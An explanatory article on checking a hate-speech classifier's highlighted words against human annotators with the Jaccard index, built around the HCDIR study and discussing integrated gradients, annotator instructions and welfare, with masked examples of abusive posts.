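# Checking a model's highlighted hate words against human annotators with the Jaccard index

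## How a model highlights hate words, and a study that checked them with three annotators

A hate-speech classifier is a program that gives a piece of text, usually a social media post, a label such as "hateful" or "not hateful". Most classifiers return only the label, so neither the post's writer nor the moderator who has to defend its removal can tell what in the text led to it. Some systems therefore highlight the words that most influenced the label. To check whether the highlights make sense, researchers ask a few people to mark the most hateful words in the same sentences, then compare the two selections. A common measure is the Jaccard index, the number of words in both selections divided by the number in at least one. It is 0 when the selections share no words and 1 when they are identical.

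Singh, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) ran a check of this kind in India. Their paper, *HCDIR*, presents a system called Hate Context Detection and Intensity Reduction, which detects hateful comments in several Indian languages, picks out the hateful words and rewrites the comments in milder terms. Three graduate students marked the hate words in forty sentences. The Jaccard index was 0.5, and the team concluded that the system performs about as well as people do. The study is small and its models are now old, but it covers every step of such a check in a few paragraphs, including the most difficult one, drawing a conclusion from the index.

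### From a post to a verdict

A classifier works with numbers, so the text must first be converted into them. A program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common words usually stay whole, but a rare one, such as the invented group name "Veltrans", might be split into "Vel" and "trans". Each token then gets a long list of numbers, called its embedding.

The classifiers in HCDIR are BERT-type transformers, neural networks with about 110 million adjustable values. Each layer recomputes every token's list of numbers using the other tokens, so the word "dog" ends up with different numbers in an insult than in a note to the vet. A special marker at the start of the text has its own list, which comes to represent the whole text. A final layer turns that list into two probabilities, one for "hate or offensive" and one for "not", and the classifier picks the label with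 the higher probability.

Google had already trained the main model, MuRIL, on text in 17 Indian languages. Singh and colleagues trained it further on hand-labelled posts. Some came from HASOC, a series of research contests using posts sampled from Twitter and Facebook, and others came from the Indian platform ShareChat and a Bengali collection of about 50,000 texts. MuRIL correctly labelled 84% of the Hindi posts from the 2019 HASOC contest and 92% of the Bengali texts.

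Those percentages concern only the labels. A classifier can reach a correct label by relying on the wrong words. *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) describes a familiar problem in which a model may label a harmless comment as toxic because the comment names a group that people often attack. Accuracy figures can hide this problem if most posts that name the group are hateful. Highlights could expose it, provided they show which words the model used.

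### How integrated gradients scores words

An attribution score measures how much a word pushed the model towards its verdict, according to an explanation method. Different methods can give the same word different scores. HCDIR uses integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced for neural networks in general.

They start from the way people assign blame, which is to compare what happened with what would have happened without the cause. The method therefore needs an input that represents the cause's absence, which they call the baseline. For a photograph, it can be a black image. For text, they recommend all-zero embeddings, while Singh and colleagues use a row of padding tokens, the blank filler that brings texts to equal length. In both cases, the model's output at the baseline should be neutral.

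The gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input number changes slightly. Sundararajan and colleagues use a one-input function to show why looking at the gradient only at the real text can mislead. The function's output rises with the input until both reach 1, then stays at 1. If the baseline is 0 and the real input is 2, the input is responsible for the whole rise in output from 0 to 1, but it gets no credit because the gradient at 2 is zero. A classifier's output may be similarly flat when its confidence is already very high.

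Integrated gradients avoids the problem by travelling from the baseline to the real input in a straight line and collecting gradients on the way:

score of input i = (real value of i − baseline value of i) × (average gradient for i along the line)

For example, suppose a model multiplies two inputs, so its output is F = x1·x2. The baseline is (0, 0) and the real input is (1, 1), so the output goes from 0 to 1. The two inputs have the same value, a, everywhere on the straight line between these points. The gradient for x1 is x2, which equals a on this line. (When x2 is near zero, changing x1 barely changes the product.) As a goes from 0 to 1, this gradient averages 0.5. Since x1 changes by 1, it scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. By the same reasoning, x2 scores 0.5. The scores sum to 1, which equals the change in output.

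Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the scores always add up to the difference between the output at the real input and the output at the baseline, a property they call completeness. A computer only approximates the average, using a limited number of steps. With twenty steps in the toy case, and the gradient taken at the end of each step, each input scores 0.525 and the total is 1.05, which is 5% too high. Sundararajan and colleagues report that between 20 and 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the true difference, and they advise developers to check the sum and add steps if it is off. Singh and colleagues do not give their number of steps.

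The toy case can also stand for a sentence in which two words are harmless apart and hateful together. The method gives each word a score of 0.5. It would give the same scores for a model that averaged the two inputs, F = (x1 + x2)/2, even though each word in that model has its effect without the other. A reader therefore can't determine from the scores whether the words have an effect only in combination. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address interactions between inputs.

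How credit is shared among the inputs is also partly a choice. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model whose output is the smaller of its two inputs, with baseline (0, 0) and real input (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the whole change to the first input, because the smaller value sets the output. An older method from economics, due to Shapley and Shubik, splits the credit evenly, and Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one result to the other is "somewhat subjective". Mathematicians have since found several sets of requirements that only integrated gradients, with its straight-line path, meets. However, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that each of these proofs fixes the path and the class of methods in advance. Which word is highlighted therefore depends on conventions such as the baseline and the path, and other conventions could highlight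 a different word.

With text there is some bookkeeping left to do. The method scores every number in every embedding. Singh and colleagues average these into one score per token, then add up the scores of the pieces of each word, on the ground that a piece has no meaning by itself. The averaging divides all tokens' scores by the same factor, so the order of the words survives, but the total no longer equals the change in the model's output. (Their printed pseudo-code also starts the line at the real text and moves away from the baseline. The formula in their main text has it the right way round, so this is probably a slip.)

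In this invented example, the classifier gives the sentence "Send the Veltrans back, they are vermin" a 0.95 probability of being hateful and gives the baseline 0.05. If we ignore the special markers and add up each embedding's scores so that completeness holds, the words' scores total 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90.

| Word | Scores of its pieces | Score of the word |
|---|---|---|
| Send | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| the | 0.01 | 0.01 |
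| Veltrans | 0.10 + 0.08 | 0.18 |
| back | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| they | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| are | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| vermin | 0.31 + 0.21 | 0.52 |

A positive score means that the word pushed the model towards its verdict, and a negative score means that the word pushed against it. The model picks are the words that an explanation method highlights as most important to the verdict. If the system keeps the top three words, the model picks are "vermin", "Veltrans" and "back". If it keeps every word with a positive score, they are six of the seven words. HCDIR describes both rules, in different places.

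"Veltrans" is the name of a group, not an insult, but in this example it contributed more to the verdict than "back" did. Attribution scores often reveal influences like this, which is part of their use. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, and found that the name "charles" pushed it towards "yes or no". Nobody explaining why a question calls for a yes or a no would point to "charles", but the highlight was useful because it showed a fault in the model.

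### Rationales, or what people mark

A rationale is the part of a text that a person or a model gives as the reason for a label. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) brought human rationales into machine learning before the hate-speech work, in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*. Annotators labelled film reviews "positive" or "negative" and highlighted the phrases that would persuade someone to see the film or to stay away.

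To teach the classifier with the highlights, they made copies of each review, each with one highlighted phrase deleted. They trained the classifier to be less sure about a copy than about the original, because the copy lacked evidence that a person had found important. With their largest training set, this raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%.

Mathew and colleagues applied the concept, which they credit to Zaidan and colleagues, to hate speech. They collected about 20,000 English posts from Twitter and Gab, another social network, and had three crowd workers label each one. When the majority labeled a post hateful or offensive, two or three workers also highlighted the words that could justify the label, averaging about 5.5 tokens per post. Mathew and colleagues used these highlights to train models and to evaluate the models' explanations. Models that classified very well did not score high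 on plausibility (how convincing an explanation is to people) or faithfulness (how accurately it reflects what the model used to classify the post). Singh and colleagues cite this finding when discussing earlier attempts to explain such models.

The study had no comparable Hindi data set to measure against. Rehman, Kasu and colleagues (2026) have since published, in *X-MuTeST*, word-level rationales for 6,004 Hindi posts from HASOC, along with Telugu and English sets. They knew of no earlier data set of this kind for Hindi or Telugu. Three annotators marked each post. The Hindi posts average about 19 words and the rationales 3.26, which makes asking for three words per sentence look reasonable.

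Rehman and colleagues also tried a newer way of getting highlights, by asking a large language model to list the hateful words. One of their examples is a Hindi post saying roughly that anyone who feels offended may comment, since dogs are allowed to bark. The annotator marked the idiom for taking offence, the word for dogs and the word for barking. GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 and a Mistral model, all from 2024 or before, listed the word for dogs but missed the other two. Nothing in this procedure ties the listed words to the computation behind a classifier's label, whereas attribution scores from integrated gradients at least start from that computation.

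### Three students and forty sentences

HCDIR uses the highlights to reword hateful comments as well as to inform the user. Once the classifier labels a comment as hateful, the system blanks out highlighted words and a language model proposes replacements. The system keeps the candidate sentence closest in meaning to the original, according to an automatic similarity measure. Singh and colleagues had a practical reason to check the highlights, because if they fall on the wrong words, the system replaces harmless words and leaves the insult in place.

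Singh and colleagues selected three graduate students from different departments, with dissimilar backgrounds, to make the pool more diverse. The students followed given instructions in what the paper calls a normal lab environment. Each had to name the three topmost hate words in each of 40 sentences in which the method had detected at most three hate words. The researchers compared these human picks with the model picks and obtained a Jaccard index of 0.5. Based on this value, they wrote that the method "performs similarly to humans on the hate speech identification test".

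The paper includes three Hindi sentences with both sets of words. The table below masks vulgar words and insults, and the English translations are approximate.

| Sentence, in English | Model picks | Human picks |
|---|---|---|
| A Gujjar (member of a north Indian community) will chop onions in your [body part], [insult] | [body part]; [insult]; में "in" | [body part]; काट "chop"; [insult] |
| Isn't this Rashidi jihadi's pyjama yellow? Today the [insult] sees a lot of brotherhood | जेहादी "jihadi"; रशीदी "Rashidi"; भाईचारा "brotherhood" | रशीदी "Rashidi"; जेहादी "jihadi"; [insult] |
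| She is a stain on the name of girls, [insult built on "sister"]; their home must be of the same standing, and their mother must go off somewhere too | बहन "sister"; [vulgar word]; लड़कियों "girls" | कलंक "stain"; बहन "sister"; की "of"; [vulgar word] |

The two sets share two words in each sentence. In the first sentence, the model's third word is "in", which isn't hateful, while the human set has "chop", which conveys the threat. In the second, the model's set omits a plain insult but includes "brotherhood", a friendly word that the writer seems to use sarcastically. The classifier may have picked up the tone, or the word may have appeared in many hateful posts in the training data, but the scores are not enough to tell which.

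The third sentence has four words marked by humans, although the task was to name three. The insult is a fixed phrase, literally "sister's" followed by a vulgar word, and Hindi writes "sister's" as two words, "sister" and "of". Whoever marked it evidently marked the whole phrase, so "of" counts as a hate word, and the model's score is lower because it left that word out.

Singh and colleagues report that the method often fails to find all the hate words in a sentence that contains many, and they give the example of a long abusive sentence in which it misses several insults. The check provides little evidence about such sentences because it includes only those where the method detected three hate words or fewer. A sentence with six insults would still qualify if the method caught two, but a student can mark at most three words and so could not record all six.

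### Details missing from the paper

The human column of the printed table has one set of words per sentence, but three students took part, and Singh and colleagues do not explain whether or how they combined the students' sets. They might have pooled all the words that any student marked, kept those that two students agreed on, or computed an index for each student and averaged the results. The choice can matter a good deal, because three people who each mark three words produce a pool of three to nine words, and a model that highlights only three words cannot match a pool of nine. Other teams state their rule. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) pools every word that any annotator highlighted, while Mathew and colleagues average the annotators' markings, so a word that three people chose counts for more than a word that one person chose.

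The wording of the instructions is missing too. "Three topmost hate words" could mean the rudest words, the words that do the most harm to their target, or the words without which the sentence would stop being hateful. In "Send the Veltrans back, they are vermin", a student looking for the rudest words might find only one and have to choose the other two some other way.

Singh and colleagues compare the system's word picks with the students', but they do not report how far the students agreed with one another, which they could have calculated from the same data. They did report agreement for the rewriting task, in which the students rated 40 rewritten sentences from 1 to 5 for how thoroughly the hate had been removed. The students' average ratings were 4.1, 4.2 and 3.8, and the paper gives a correlation of 0.86 between the raters.

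Singh and colleagues also report the 0.5 without an error margin or a chance level, which is the average Jaccard index that random picks would reach. It is unclear which sentences the figure covers, because they describe "a sample of 40 sentences from each instance", which could mean 40 in all or 40 per data set. The single index suggests 40 in all, but they don't say which language the sentences were in, which of the several classifiers they used, or how they drew the sample.

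The paper's algorithm also keeps the five words with the highest scores, while annotators are asked for three, so the two sets can never match exactly. Restricting the sample to sentences with at most three detected words may have been meant to solve this. But the paper never defines when a high-scoring word counts as a detected hate word, and if any positive score were enough, few long sentences would have three or fewer. A year later, most of the same team published a journal version, Ghosh, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *SafeSpeech*, which covers five Indian languages and again relies on human evaluation for the word-picking step. That version compares the system's top three words with three words from each annotator, which removes the mismatch.

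### From 0.5 to "similar to humans"

Despite these gaps, the model may well pick words much as people do. But the Jaccard index supports that conclusion only if the reader accepts four premises. A fifth is needed to conclude that the highlights are a good explanation of the verdict.

1. **The people and the model answered the same question.** The students named the most hateful words. Integrated gradients ranks words by their influence on a probability, and a group's name, or even "in", can have influence without being hateful. If the questions differ, a low index could come from a method that works perfectly, and a high one may owe something to luck.

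2. **An index of 0.5 is well above the chance level.** Some of the sentences are short, and three words picked blindly from a short sentence will sometimes hit. A list of known swear words would presumably do better than blind picking, with no model at all. In the first of the printed examples the two shared words are both vulgarities that such a list would contain.

3. **People overlap with each other about as much.** "Similarly to humans" is a comparison, and its other half is the human-human overlap, the average Jaccard index between pairs of annotators who marked the same sentences. If two students typically reach 0.5 with each other, the system is level with them. If they reach 0.8, it is well behind, and the same 0.5 would support the opposite conclusion.

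4. **Three people and forty sentences are enough.** Another three students, or another forty sentences, would have given a somewhat different index. The premise is that the difference would be too small to matter, for readers of Hindi in general and for hateful posts in general, including those with more than three detected hate words.

5. **Overlap with people shows that an explanation is good.** Sundararajan and colleagues had doubts about a similar test for images, which measures how much of the attribution falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. Sometimes the surroundings contribute to the model's verdict, as the leaf under a butterfly did in one of their pictures, and then a correct attribution falls partly outside the box. They found that no empirical test they could think of separated a misbehaving model from a misbehaving attribution method. The same trouble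 arises with words. If a classifier condemns posts because they mention Veltrans, an accurate highlight lands on "Veltrans", the annotators mark "vermin", and the index goes down. A method that always highlighted the rudest word in the sentence, whatever the classifier had relied on, would score better.

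## Recruiting annotators and telling them what to mark

Singh and colleagues asked for the "three topmost hate words." Careful readers of the same sentence can mark different words just because they understand a request like this differently.

### Four questions about one sentence

Suppose three people mark words in the sentence "Send the Veltrans back, they are vermin". The first marks the words that are most offensive in themselves, which means only "vermin", since every other word is harmless on its own. The second marks the words that justify the label "hateful", and adds "Send" and "back" because the demand to expel people is part of the justification. The third marks the words that would have to be removed or replaced for the sentence to stop being hateful. Deleting "vermin" would leave the demand in place, but replacing "Veltrans" with "rats" would turn the sentence into a remark about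 pests, so this person marks only "Veltrans".

An annotator could also try to guess which words the model used. In the worked example, "vermin", "Veltrans" and "back" had the highest attribution scores, but nobody could tell that by reading the sentence.

| Question | Words marked | Jaccard index with the model picks |
|---|---|---|
| Which words are most offensive in themselves? | vermin | 1/3 = 0.33 |
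| Which words justify the label? | Send, back, vermin | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Which words would have to go for the hate to disappear? | Veltrans | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| Which words did the model use? | vermin, Veltrans, back (a perfect guess) | 3/3 = 1 |

If one annotator marks "vermin" and another marks "Veltrans", their marks have no word in common, although the two may agree about everything in the sentence. Someone who saw only the marks would think they had read the sentence in opposite ways.

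The question about removal is closest in form to integrated gradients, which compares the model's output for the full text with its output for a blank one. It also suits HCDIR's purpose of removing hate by replacing words. But it is still about the annotator's judgment, while integrated gradients explains the classifier's. "Topmost hate words" also most naturally means the offensive ones.

So the people and the model answered only roughly the same question. A high index would still be informative, since it would mean that the words that most influence the model tend to be ones that people object to.

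### What other researchers asked for

Mathew and colleagues asked the HateXplain crowd workers to highlight words that justified a label, but it is unclear whose label. Their introduction refers to the annotators' own decision, while their description of the procedure refers to the final label, which was decided by majority vote. They tried to have the same people label and highlight each post, but this was not always possible, so some workers had to justify a label that other people had chosen.

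This complicates a later finding by Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026). In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, they studied HateXplain posts on which annotators were split between "hateful" and "offensive". Some pairs of annotators had highlighted exactly the same words but chosen different labels. Muhumuza and colleagues infer that the two people weighed the same evidence but had different thresholds for calling a post hateful. That is plausible, but if both were justifying the majority's label, they had a reason to mark the same words whatever they thought of the post.

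Much of the other work concerns "toxic" comments, a broader class that includes rude and disrespectful remarks as well as hate speech. In *SemEval-2021 Task 5*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2021) describe a contest in which programs had to find toxic spans, the stretches of text that make a comment toxic. To get human spans, they told crowd workers that most earlier annotators had judged the comments toxic and that they wanted to know which parts were responsible. They told the workers to "extract the toxic word sequences". This is a slightly different task, because "send" and "back" are partly responsible for the hatefulness of the Veltrans sentence, but few people would call them toxic words.

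The workers also had to assign each span to one of five categories, such as insult or threat. The organisers included this step mainly to engage them in the task, and merged the categories afterwards. The categories may still have influenced what the workers marked, because people who have to categorise every span will tend to look for words that fit a category.

The instructions for TRuST, a collection of toxic comments with marked spans, lean towards marking the words whose removal would make a comment non-toxic. Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025), in *Something Just Like TRuST*, asked for the words that cause a statement's toxicity. In their example, a sentence saying that we need to ignore the needs of disabled people, they mark only "ignore". The word is not a slur, but replacing it with "meet" removes the toxicity.

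By contrast, *LaSEr-Edit* (2024), which concerns the editing of toxic text, told annotators to mark the tokens they intuitively judged toxic, without considering how the sentence might be edited later. In *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (2026), experts answered a fifth question by marking the passages of Brazilian Portuguese texts that matter morally.

The marked words differ between collections. In HateXplain's rationales for hateful posts, two of the three most common content words are slurs, and the third is "moslems", an old spelling of a group's name. For offensive posts, "white" is among the top three. In the SemEval data, the most common are words such as "stupid" and "idiot". A group's name helps to justify the label "hateful", so one would expect this difference if the two sets of workers were answering different questions.

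Schouten, Barbarestani and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection*, tested how well models trained on human-marked spans from one dataset, SemEval or HateXplain, predict the spans marked in the other. They measured overlap with F1, reported on a scale from 0 to 100. A BERT model trained on SemEval scored 64.4 on other SemEval comments, while one trained on HateXplain scored 25.7 on them. On HateXplain, the model trained there scored 74.9 and the one trained on SemEval scored 42.7. One typical mistake was to include the target of the abuse in the span.

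These drops cannot be attributed entirely to the instructions, because the datasets' text also came from different sources. Mathew and colleagues found HateXplain's posts by searching social networks for words on a list, whereas the SemEval comments come from a commenting service for news sites. To isolate the effect of the wording, researchers would have to give the same sentences to randomly chosen groups of annotators and ask each group a different question.

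### Three words, free highlighting and phrases

Singh and colleagues asked for exactly three words. A fixed number prevents one annotator from marking half the sentence while another marks a single word, and it makes every set the same size as a model's top three. The drawback is that annotators must sometimes pick words they don't consider hateful. Suppose an annotator thinks that only "vermin" is hateful but must name two more words. If the annotator adds "Veltrans" and "back", which are the model's other two picks, the index is 1. If the annotator adds "Send" and "they" instead, the index falls to 0.2, even though the annotator's opinion of the sentence is the same.

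Letting annotators highlight freely removes the filler, but the length of what they mark then varies widely. *UTNLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021), a paper by one of the contest's teams, reports that spans in the human data range from 1 to 176 words, with an average of 2.29. Its examples show that annotators marked some words that aren't toxic and missed some that are.

Marking more words can lower or raise an annotator's Jaccard score. Against the same three model picks, an annotator who marks "vermin" scores 0.33 and one who marks the phrase "they are vermin" scores 0.2, but one who marks all seven words scores highest, at 3/7, or 0.43. *LaSEr-Edit* tries to limit this variation by telling annotators to mark the minimum necessary span. Researchers can also let annotators mark as many words as they like and number them by importance, then cut the human and model lists to the same length.

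Most spans in the SemEval training data are single words, but some are phrases, such as "white trash" and "mentally ill". An annotator who can pick only single words has to decide whether to include "white" and "ill", which are not insults by themselves. Integrated gradients divides the credit for a phrase among its words, so a cut-off may keep one word and drop the other. Researchers can avoid some of these accidental mismatches by telling annotators whether to mark whole phrases and applying the same rule to the model's highlights.

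### Who does the marking

Crowdsourcing gives researchers a large and varied pool of annotators, but they have to screen it. Mathew and colleagues admitted only workers with at least 5,000 accepted tasks and an acceptance rate of 95%, then gave each candidate 20 posts in a pilot. Of the 621 people who took part, they kept 253. The pilot tested whether candidates could classify posts and name the targeted group. It did not include highlighting, although the researchers later relied on the selected workers to highlight words.

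For the SemEval comments, Pavlopoulos and colleagues tested candidates with quiz questions and planned for seven raters per post, but some posts had as few as two. Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues (2022) report three raters per post in a longer account of the collection, *From the Detection of Toxic Spans in Online Discussions to the Analysis*. These raters came from the crowdsourcing platform's smallest group of highly experienced contributors.

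Students are easier to train. Atil and colleagues hired six undergraduates in computer or data science, from Indian, Chinese and white backgrounds, and gave them three rounds of training. The students labelled the targeted groups first, then toxicity, and marked the words last, when only three of the six were still available. The word marks therefore came from a less varied group than the other labels. The researchers say they lacked the money to recruit more students.

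Other teams rely on experts or do the marking themselves. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that two experts annotated HateBRXplain, a 2025 collection of 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians. For *ToxiSpanSE* (2023), which covers rude comments in software reviews, two of the authors, a woman and a man, independently marked 3,757 toxic comments. They followed written rules from an earlier project to make their choices less subjective.

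Training and written rules make marks more consistent, which helps if the aim is to apply a moderation policy. They are less helpful for a claim that a system performs "similarly to humans", because annotators with three rounds of training may agree with one another because they learned the same rules, and untrained readers might pick other words. Without the instructions from the HCDIR study, a reader can't tell whether its three students represent trained annotators or untrained readers.

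Annotators from the targeted group may understand language that others misread. Mathew and colleagues point out that many African Americans use a variant of an anti-Black slur in everyday online conversation. An annotator who doesn't recognise this usage may mark the word as hateful. Unfamiliar terms can also make harmless comments look hateful. *Diagnosing Hate Speech Classification* (2024) found that annotators sometimes wrongly labelled long comments containing "MLK", the initials of Martin Luther King, as hate speech. It also found a statistically significant difference between women's and other annotators' ratings of comments containing an anti-Black slur.

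But these differences can be modest. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) compared what white annotators and annotators of colour associate with hate speech. The two groups responded largely to the same cues, with a smaller difference that may come from their cultural or linguistic knowledge. Both studies concern ratings of whole comments, so the effect on which words annotators pick could be smaller or larger. As a cheaper substitute, Atil and colleagues told their students to think as members of the targeted group. This may make people more attentive, but it can't give them knowledge they lack.

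Annotators' command of the language matters for similar reasons. Singh and colleagues don't give their students' first languages. The annotators in *LaSEr-Edit* had a translation beside each text. A translation conveys the general meaning, but annotators have to mark the original words, and someone who depends on the translation may not know which of those words express the insult. In the Hindi post about barking dogs from Rehman and colleagues, the annotator marked an idiom for taking offence, which a weak reader of Hindi could easily miss.

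### Sentences in which no word is hateful

Hate is implicit when a sentence conveys it without using any hateful word. For instance, the invented sentence "Funny how clean this street was before the Veltrans moved in" implies that the Veltrans are dirty. The insult comes from the combination of words, none of which is hateful alone.

An annotator who must name three words will name three even if none is hateful, perhaps "Veltrans", "clean" and "Funny". Suppose the model picks "Veltrans", "clean" and "before". The Jaccard index is then 2/4, or 0.5, the same as the HCDIR result, although neither set contains a hateful word. The score looks normal because the sentence has few content words, and both the annotator and the model chose from them.

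Pavlopoulos and colleagues let workers tick a box instead of marking words if they thought the comment was not toxic, and a different box if they would have had to mark all of it. In the 2022 account, about 5,000 of the 11,000 comments had no span that most annotators agreed on, even though at least half of the original raters had judged each of them toxic. One of these comments complains about Portlanders moving to California and ruining the culture, and it is hard to say which word in it is toxic.

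An empty result can mean that the annotators found no particular word to blame, that they marked different words and none got a majority, or that they rejected the original verdict that the comment was toxic. When five annotators re-examined 87 of the comments, a majority judged only 51 to be toxic. Schouten and colleagues raise the first two possibilities for the contest version of the data, where the share of comments without a span is much lower, at 6.1% in the training set and 19.7% in the test set. The difference from the earlier figure suggests that the share depends heavily on how researchers collect and combine the marks.

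Kotyushev, Glazkova and Morozov (2021), in *MIPT-NSU-UTMN at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, report that their model often marked words in comments that had no marks in the human data. In a comment calling Hillary Clinton a serial killer and a thief, it marked "serial killer" and "thief". The contest's scoring counts this as a complete failure, though many readers would agree with the model's marks. They also question the human marks in some other comments.

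Atil and colleagues offered a similar option, letting their students mark either individual words or the entire sentence. The students chose the entire sentence in 33% of the cases where they marked anything. A top-three list cannot match a mark that long. For the eleven-word sentence about the clean street, the best possible index would be 3/11, or 0.27. It makes more sense to count such sentences separately than to average their scores with the rest, because the low score reflects a limit of word highlights in general. The HCDIR paper mentions no such option. If it had none, its forty sentences could include some that the students would have preferred to mark entirely or not at all, and these could not be identified from the single index of 0.5.

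### Rating highlights that are already there

In all these procedures, the annotators mark the words without seeing the model's highlights. The alternative is to show people the highlights and ask how good they are. Muscato and colleagues did this with forty posts from HateXplain and five people of different ages, genders and nationalities. The highlights came from a BERT model trained partly on human rationales. The researchers included posts with right and wrong labels and right and wrong highlights, so that some of the explanations deserved a low rating.

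The five people saw each post with the model's label and highlights and gave three ratings from 1 to 5. For plausibility, they judged whether the highlights made sense and whether they would have chosen similar words to justify the label. For faithfulness, they judged whether the highlights reflected what had probably influenced the model. For what Muscato and colleagues call complexity, they judged how clear and helpful the explanation was.

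Muscato and colleagues found low agreement overall and printed one post with high agreement and one with low agreement. In the high-agreement post, the writer says that a moderate Muslim (the post uses a slur) who does not oppose the religion's extremists is a worthless dog who deserves to be called a terrorist. The low-agreement post is a joke that girls who join the Boy Scouts should bring the boys sandwiches "like real women". Each row of ratings below is in descending order, so a column does not show one person's ratings.

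| Rating | Post about extremists | Post about Boy Scouts |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | 4, 4, 4, 4, 3 | 4, 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Faithfulness | 5, 5, 5, 5, 3 | 4, 4, 4, 3, 2 |
| Complexity | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 2, 2, 1 |

The model highlighted eleven different words in the post about extremists, including the slur, "dog" and "terrorist", but also "if", "do", "my" and "who". It omitted "worthless". Four of the five people still gave this selection a 4 for plausibility, on a scale where 5 means a close match with what a person would select. Someone marking the post without seeing the model's selection might well have chosen the slur, "worthless", "dog" and "terrorist". The two sets would share three words out of twelve in total, so the Jaccard index would be only 0.25. The raters apparently tolerated the extra words because most of the important ones were there.

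In the joke about the Boy Scouts, the model highlighted "joining", "better", "be", "bring", "real" and "women", along with the name of the organisation. It left out "sandwiches", which conveys much of the stereotype. Muscato and colleagues attribute the spread of ratings to the post being implicitly and ambiguously hateful. The raters had little basis for deciding whether a partial list of harmless words explains a sexist joke.

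Unlike blind marking, rating lets annotators accept a sensible highlight they would not have thought of, and it does not penalize the model for choosing one of two equally good words. But people can approve of a selection they would never have made, and a rating of 4 does not show which words they thought were missing. The faithfulness ratings have a more basic weakness, because the raters saw only the model's label and its highlights. Four of them gave the post about extremists a 5, but they could judge only whether the highlighted words looked influential, not whether the model had used them.

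Seeing the model's highlights may also influence which words people mark. Psychologists call the effect of a first suggestion on later judgements anchoring, and a word in bold can act as a suggestion. Muscato and colleagues did not have a second group mark the same posts blind, without seeing the highlights, so their results don't show how strong the effect was. An experiment could measure it by giving one group clean sentences, another the model's highlights and a third a few randomly highlighted words, then asking all three to mark the words themselves. If the third group marked more of the random words than the first did, the highlighting would be influencing their choices. Until someone has measured this for hate words, blind marking is the safer basis for claiming that a model and people choose alike.

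### The annotators' exposure to abuse

Marking hateful words requires people to read abuse closely, often in large amounts. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) used Gab posts annotated by 18 trained research assistants, who coded an average of 5,109 posts each. Mathew and colleagues had 253 workers provide three labels for each of about 20,000 posts, or about 240 posts per person if the work was shared evenly. A larger pool lowers each person's exposure but gives researchers less opportunity to train people or notice when someone is struggling.

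Atil and colleagues cite research that links exposure to toxic content with prejudice, stress, depression and reduced empathy. These effects are a reason to protect annotators, and they could also affect the data. Annotators who become less sensitive as they work may mark different words on the last day than they would have on the first. Researchers can check for this by repeating some early sentences near the end. The risk is presumably small in a study with forty sentences.

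Common safeguards for annotators are modest. Mathew and colleagues warned workers explicitly before they began, and Pavlopoulos and colleagues used only raters who had agreed to see adult content. Atil and colleagues paid their students $10 an hour. *LaSEr-Edit* let annotators skip a text that was ambiguous or too toxic to review and leave a comment explaining why.

Good data and annotators' welfare conflict most when the annotators belong to the targeted group. Muhumuza and colleagues want members of targeted groups to review content about their own communities, because their view of where offence becomes hatred may differ from the majority's. But they warn that repeated exposure to slurs and threats is psychologically harmful. They call for, at a minimum, fair pay, voluntary participation with clear warnings, mental-health support and care in deciding who may speak for a community.

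These protections should include the right to skip texts, but skipping changes the sample. Annotators are likely to skip the sentences that are most abusive or hardest to interpret, and they would probably agree less about the hard ones. The remaining sentences may therefore give a higher Jaccard index than the full set would, so researchers who allow skipping should report how many sentences annotators skipped and why.

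## How the Jaccard index is computed from word picks

Once the annotators have finished, each sentence has two sets of words, the model picks M and the human picks H. In symbols, the Jaccard index J is:

J = |M ∩ H| / |M ∪ H|

The vertical bars mean "the number of words in", ∩ stands for the words the sets share, and ∪ stands for all the words in either set, each counted once. The easiest way to calculate the index by hand is to count the shared words, s, and compute J = s / (|M| + |H| − s). Subtracting s is necessary because |M| + |H| counts every shared word twice.

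The index comes from botany, where Paul Jaccard wanted to know around 1900 how similar the plant life was in different parts of the Alps. An early review, *Statistical methods in phytogeography*, describes how he took a census of similarly situated localities of about the same area, then expressed the number of species common to two of them as a percentage of all the species found in either. The index spread to other fields that compare things by the presence or absence of many characteristics, as Podani explains in *The wonder of the Jaccard coefficient*.

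The Jaccard index suits word picks because most words in a sentence go unpicked. Suppose a model and a person each pick three words from a 30-word post and have none in common. They still agree on the 24 words that neither picked, so their simple percentage agreement is 80%. The Jaccard index excludes those 24 words, so it is 0.

### Three picks against three

When both sets contain three words, the index has only four possible values.

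| Shared words | Words in either set | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |

If the model and the person each pick three words in a sentence and agree on two, the Jaccard index is 0.5. The model found two of the person's three words, which is better than the "half right" that 0.5 suggests. One wrong pick lowers the score this much because the word the model picked wrongly and the word it missed both count as mismatches.

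The three Hindi examples that Singh and colleagues print can be checked by hand. In each, the model and human sets share two words. In the first two examples, both sets have three words, so the index is 2/4, or 0.5. In the third, the human set has four words, so the index is 2/5, or 0.4. The three examples average 0.47, close to the reported 0.5.

The third score depends on how one counts the insult, which is several words long in Hindi. Leaving out the word "of" would make the index 0.5. Counting the whole phrase as one item would lower it to 1/3, because the human set would then contain "stain" and the phrase, and the model's set would contain "girls" and the phrase.

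### F1 and the version with a threshold

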